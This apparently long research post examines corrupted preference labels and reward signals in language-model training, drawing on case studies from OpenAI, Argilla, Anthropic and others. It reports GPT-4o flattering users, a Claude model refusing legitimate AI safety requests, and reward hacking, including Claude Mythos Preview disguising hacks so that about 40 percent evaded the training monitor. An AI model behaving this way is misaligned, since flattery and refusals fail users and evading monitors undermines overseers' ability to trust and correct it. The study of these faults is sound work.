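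A team auditing preference labels would have to choose carefully what to estimate. If it used this rule to estimate the overall rejection rate, harmful requests would get only about 6 percent of the checks, barely more than their 5 percent share of the data. They would get more only if the team gave more weight to errors on harmful requests, which ATLAS allows.

Knowing what the labels reward also helps. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data into a few simpler features, on the differences between the two answers in each pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how that feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

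In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 points, but in data from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A reward model trained on the Arena data scored only 8.9 percent on the safety section of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25 percent. A score that far below guessing is a useful warning sign of wrong labels, because a model that had learned too little would score close to 25 percent. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the safety score rose to 46.2 percent and the other scores did not clearly change.

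The method needs no second set of labels, but a faulty script and annotators who dislike refusals can look the same in its results, so someone still has to read the pairs to decide which is the cause. It is also limited to 32 features per dataset, so a fault confined to one rare kind of request might be too narrow to get its own feature.

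## Is partial corruption the realistic case?

How carefully a developer should check labels depends partly on which faults occur. The best-known recorded fault reversed the whole training signal, but most of the others reversed only part of it. Several of these cases involve rewards instead of preference labels, but in each one a developer trained a model on a signal that differed from the one they intended.

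### A total reversal at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early attempt to train a language model on human choices. One task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

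While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The code probably combined the reward and the penalty before reversing the total, which would have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural text. Reversing the penalty's own sign would have canceled that effect. The model therefore kept writing fluent English while it learned to produce the content that people rated lowest. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

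The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. By then it was obvious, because all of the output was explicit. They suggest giving any labeler who sees such text a way to stop the training, like the cord that lets a Toyota factory worker halt the production line.

Partial problems in the same project were harder to notice. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the model was training, and they often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended, sometimes well after. Label quality was modest even when nothing had gone wrong. On the book passages, two labelers picked the same continuation 38 percent of the time. Guessing would produce 25 percent agreement, and two of the authors agreed with each other 62 percent of the time.

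The labels for a summarization task had a more consistent problem. Labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspect that some labelers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying. Copying kept 26 of 30 summaries accurate, so the labels weren't simply wrong. But the win rate didn't show that the model had learned to copy.

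### The fault in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the experiments above, was first released with some of its lowest overall scores changed to high ones. GPT-4 had rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and had also written a critique with an overall score. According to the bug report, dvsrepo's *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), overall scores of 1 or less became scores such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. Code that multiplied every score up to 1 by ten would produce this pattern.

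The report dates from November 27, 2023, about eight weeks after the paper that introduced the dataset. By then a team at Hugging Face had used the data to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular small chat model. People at Argilla, which makes data-labeling software, found the fault. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* explains that they sorted the examples by score and read the ones at the top. Many answers with a perfect 10 came with a scathing critique.

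The critiques made the fault easy to recognize. Asking people to explain their choices is a weak check on their attention, but a stored explanation can reveal a later error in the code, because the error changes the score and not the explanation. Sorting also helped by bringing the faulty examples to the top.

Argilla traced the fault to about 2,000 examples in UltraFeedback, or roughly 3 percent of its approximately 64,000 prompts if each example is a separate prompt. These errors were much worse than ordinary ones because they could turn the worst answer to a prompt into the chosen one.

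Accounts of this fault often cite a much larger number. Argilla built a new version of the dataset that ranked answers by the average of the four ratings instead of the overall score, and this changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. Most of these changes came from using a different measure of quality, so they don't show that half of the original labels were wrong. Each prompt also has four answers, so a new favorite may have been a close second before. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's ratings to one verdict also forces a choice between helpfulness and safety when the more helpful answer is the less safe one.

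Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and the new labels. Argilla reports these scores:

| Model | Labels based on | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Overall score, with the fault | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.1 | 12.7 |
| Notus-7B-v1 | Average of four ratings | 7.30 | 91.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |

The two models' scores are close even though half of the chosen answers differ. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2,000 faulty examples. But it does show why nobody had suspected bad labels, since Zephyr had scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on AlpacaEval with only 7 billion parameters.

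### Ordinary errors at scale

Datasets with no known bug also contain many doubtful labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and then reversed every label that the finished reward model disputed. That was 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20 percent in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the model before DPO:

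| Labels | Anthropic's data, win rate | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Disputed labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the gain on Anthropic's data is too large to be chance, but the gain on TL;DR isn't.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible for Anthropic's data, though more consistent labels might also help a small model, whether or not they are more accurate. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, however, a similar reversal lowered the score on Anthropic's data, so the gain from reversing disputed labels seems to depend a lot on the setup.

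If the repaired labels are all correct, the original errors removed 4.7 of a possible 5.7 points of improvement on Anthropic's data, but only 0.8 of 10.2 points on TL;DR. The error rates, 25 and 20 percent, are too similar to explain this difference. Perhaps most of the disputed TL;DR labels were for pairs of summaries of nearly equal quality, where either label does little harm.

Some ordinary errors are also biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Annotators who were less consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points lower on average than the more consistent annotators did. Removing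 the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

That doesn't mean 18.6 percent of the verdicts had been wrong. Consistent annotators aren't always right, and a smaller panel will change some close votes by chance. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators will tend to look more reliable than lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen for this in advance. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

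### Partial faults in commercial models

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

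Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations were positive, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. By April 27, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

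In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the reward came from the thumbs ratings, so we can't compare that share with a flip rate. The ratings also recorded what users really thought of the answers, so they weren't mistakes. As with the Chatbot Arena data that made Tülu 2 less safe, the problem was using real preferences to train for something else. The case is still useful because it shows that a partly misleading signal passed a major developer's tests.

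A different kind of fault affected part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The code that assigned rewards had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out the revealing parts. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the error affected about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The share within those areas must therefore have been higher than 8 percent.

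The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic checks its training tasks for faulty rewards before using them and had fixed many problems this way, but it acknowledges that the checks miss some. It doesn't know how much the error changed the final model, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets.

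Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticizes Anthropic for taking so long to notice the fault in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood argues that this should have prompted a wider search. It estimates that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the larger fault. This fits the arithmetic, since 100 random inputs will almost certainly include at least one faulty input if 8 percent are faulty. The chance is only about 1 percent if 0.01 percent are faulty.

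Redwood also proposes automatically testing whether the reward changes when only the reasoning in a sample is changed. Developers could test an import script similarly by adding at least one pair with a known correct label for each source file and checking whether the imported labels are correct.

Anthropic's report mentions another partial fault: a Claude model had begun to refuse legitimate requests about AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between two of its safety datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists several faults that came to light later in the year, in the company's August report, including direct training on misaligned behavior in a production run.

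### Three views of partial corruption

One view is that partial noise is common and mostly harmless. Careful judges disagree on 20 to 40 percent of pairs, yet models tuned on such labels have become much more helpful. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered one reward model's accuracy by less than a point, and correcting a fifth of the TL;DR labels brought little improvement. Ghafouri and colleagues describe, but reject, the reasoning behind this view, which is that inconsistencies are small deviations that average out in a large dataset.

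More data averages out random errors, but not errors in a consistent direction. If inconsistent annotators are more permissive about harm, a dataset ten times the size will have the same bias. The good results also come largely from average win rates and accuracy, which can hide a loss in one area.

A second view is that partial corruption is the dangerous case because ordinary metrics miss it. The recorded events support this. OpenAI's researchers saw the 2019 bug's effect as soon as they looked at the output, while the GPT-4o update passed its evaluations and Anthropic's error affected three models. Redwood argues that training can mask many faults that may still harm a model's behavior.

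But metrics also miss many partial faults because those faults have very little effect. A fault is dangerous only if it does real harm that the tests don't measure, and we still don't know how much harm Anthropic's error did. Total reversals aren't always obvious either. The 2019 bug stood out because reversing the preference for happy stories under those instructions produced pornography. If the labels had taught the model to be concise, reversing them would have produced long-winded answers, which a busy team might have attributed to the model's style. When Wu, Wang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model only for incorrect answers, its score on MATH-500 rose by 16 points.

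On the third view, the damage depends on where the errors fall rather than how many there are. The clearest evidence comes from SAFER, where flipping labels on safety pairs harmed safety far more than flipping the same number at random. The RLTHF results also fit this view, since similar error rates did very different amounts of damage in the two datasets.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) adds that the harm can spread beyond the topic of the wrong labels. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers that taught a preference for harmful advice. The reward models then also preferred harmful answers when the questions were open-ended and on general subjects. A control group showed no such change after training on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. Language models trained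 on the same harmful pairs shifted much less than the reward models did.

In that experiment, the final stage of training used only harmful pairs. A thousand such pairs scattered through 100,000 good ones would probably do less harm, because the good pairs would counteract them. The result matters most to developers who train in stages and finish on a small specialized dataset, where one bad file could make up most of the final stage's data. If the harm spreads, it should at least be easier to find, since a test on almost any subject might reveal it.

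The third view explains the most evidence, but the number of errors still matters. Enough random flips will ruin any dataset, and within a single topic the number of errors determines whether most labels are still correct. The useful measurements are the error rate for each kind of pair and the direction of the errors. Partial noise is mostly harmless when the rate is low for every kind of pair and the errors don't favor one direction, but overall metrics are likely to miss a high error rate in a small group of pairs.

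### Faults that nobody noticed

We can't tell from the recorded cases how often partial corruption happens, because they include only the faults that someone noticed. If developers notice every total reversal but only one in ten partial faults, a record of one total reversal and five partial faults would mean that 50 partial faults had occurred. If they notice half of the partial faults, it would mean ten. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so either number could be right.

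Selective publication distorts the record further, and for total reversals it may do so in the opposite direction. A developer who finds a reversed sign after an hour of training will usually fix it and tell no one, so total reversals may be far more common than one famous example suggests. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. The same problem affects *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases of AI agents behaving badly by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Of the 24 incidents METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports and three from OpenAI's, probably more because Anthropic publishes more details than because it has more incidents. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

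A team can estimate how many faults its checks miss by planting some on purpose and counting how many the checks find. If it plants 20 and the checks catch 15, the checks find about three quarters of faults like those. If the same checks have also found six real faults, there were probably about eight real faults in total.

Anthropic tested part of its training monitoring in this way with realistic reward hacks, in which a model earns a reward without properly doing the task. The monitoring caught about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. In one that it didn't reliably catch, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it, which is close to a wrong label. When Claude Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise hacks that the monitoring normally caught, about 40 percent of those hacks no longer set off a serious alarm. A detection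 rate measured with planted faults therefore applies only to real faults that resemble them, and the test is least likely to include faults that nobody has thought of.

A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious first, but it detects some faults much more easily than others. Anyone who reads an input to the reward code can see whether it contains the model's reasoning, so 100 samples are enough to find a fault that affects 8 percent of inputs. A single reversed preference label looks the same as an annotator's mistake, so an audit that samples the whole dataset would need thousands of pairs to detect the faulty import.
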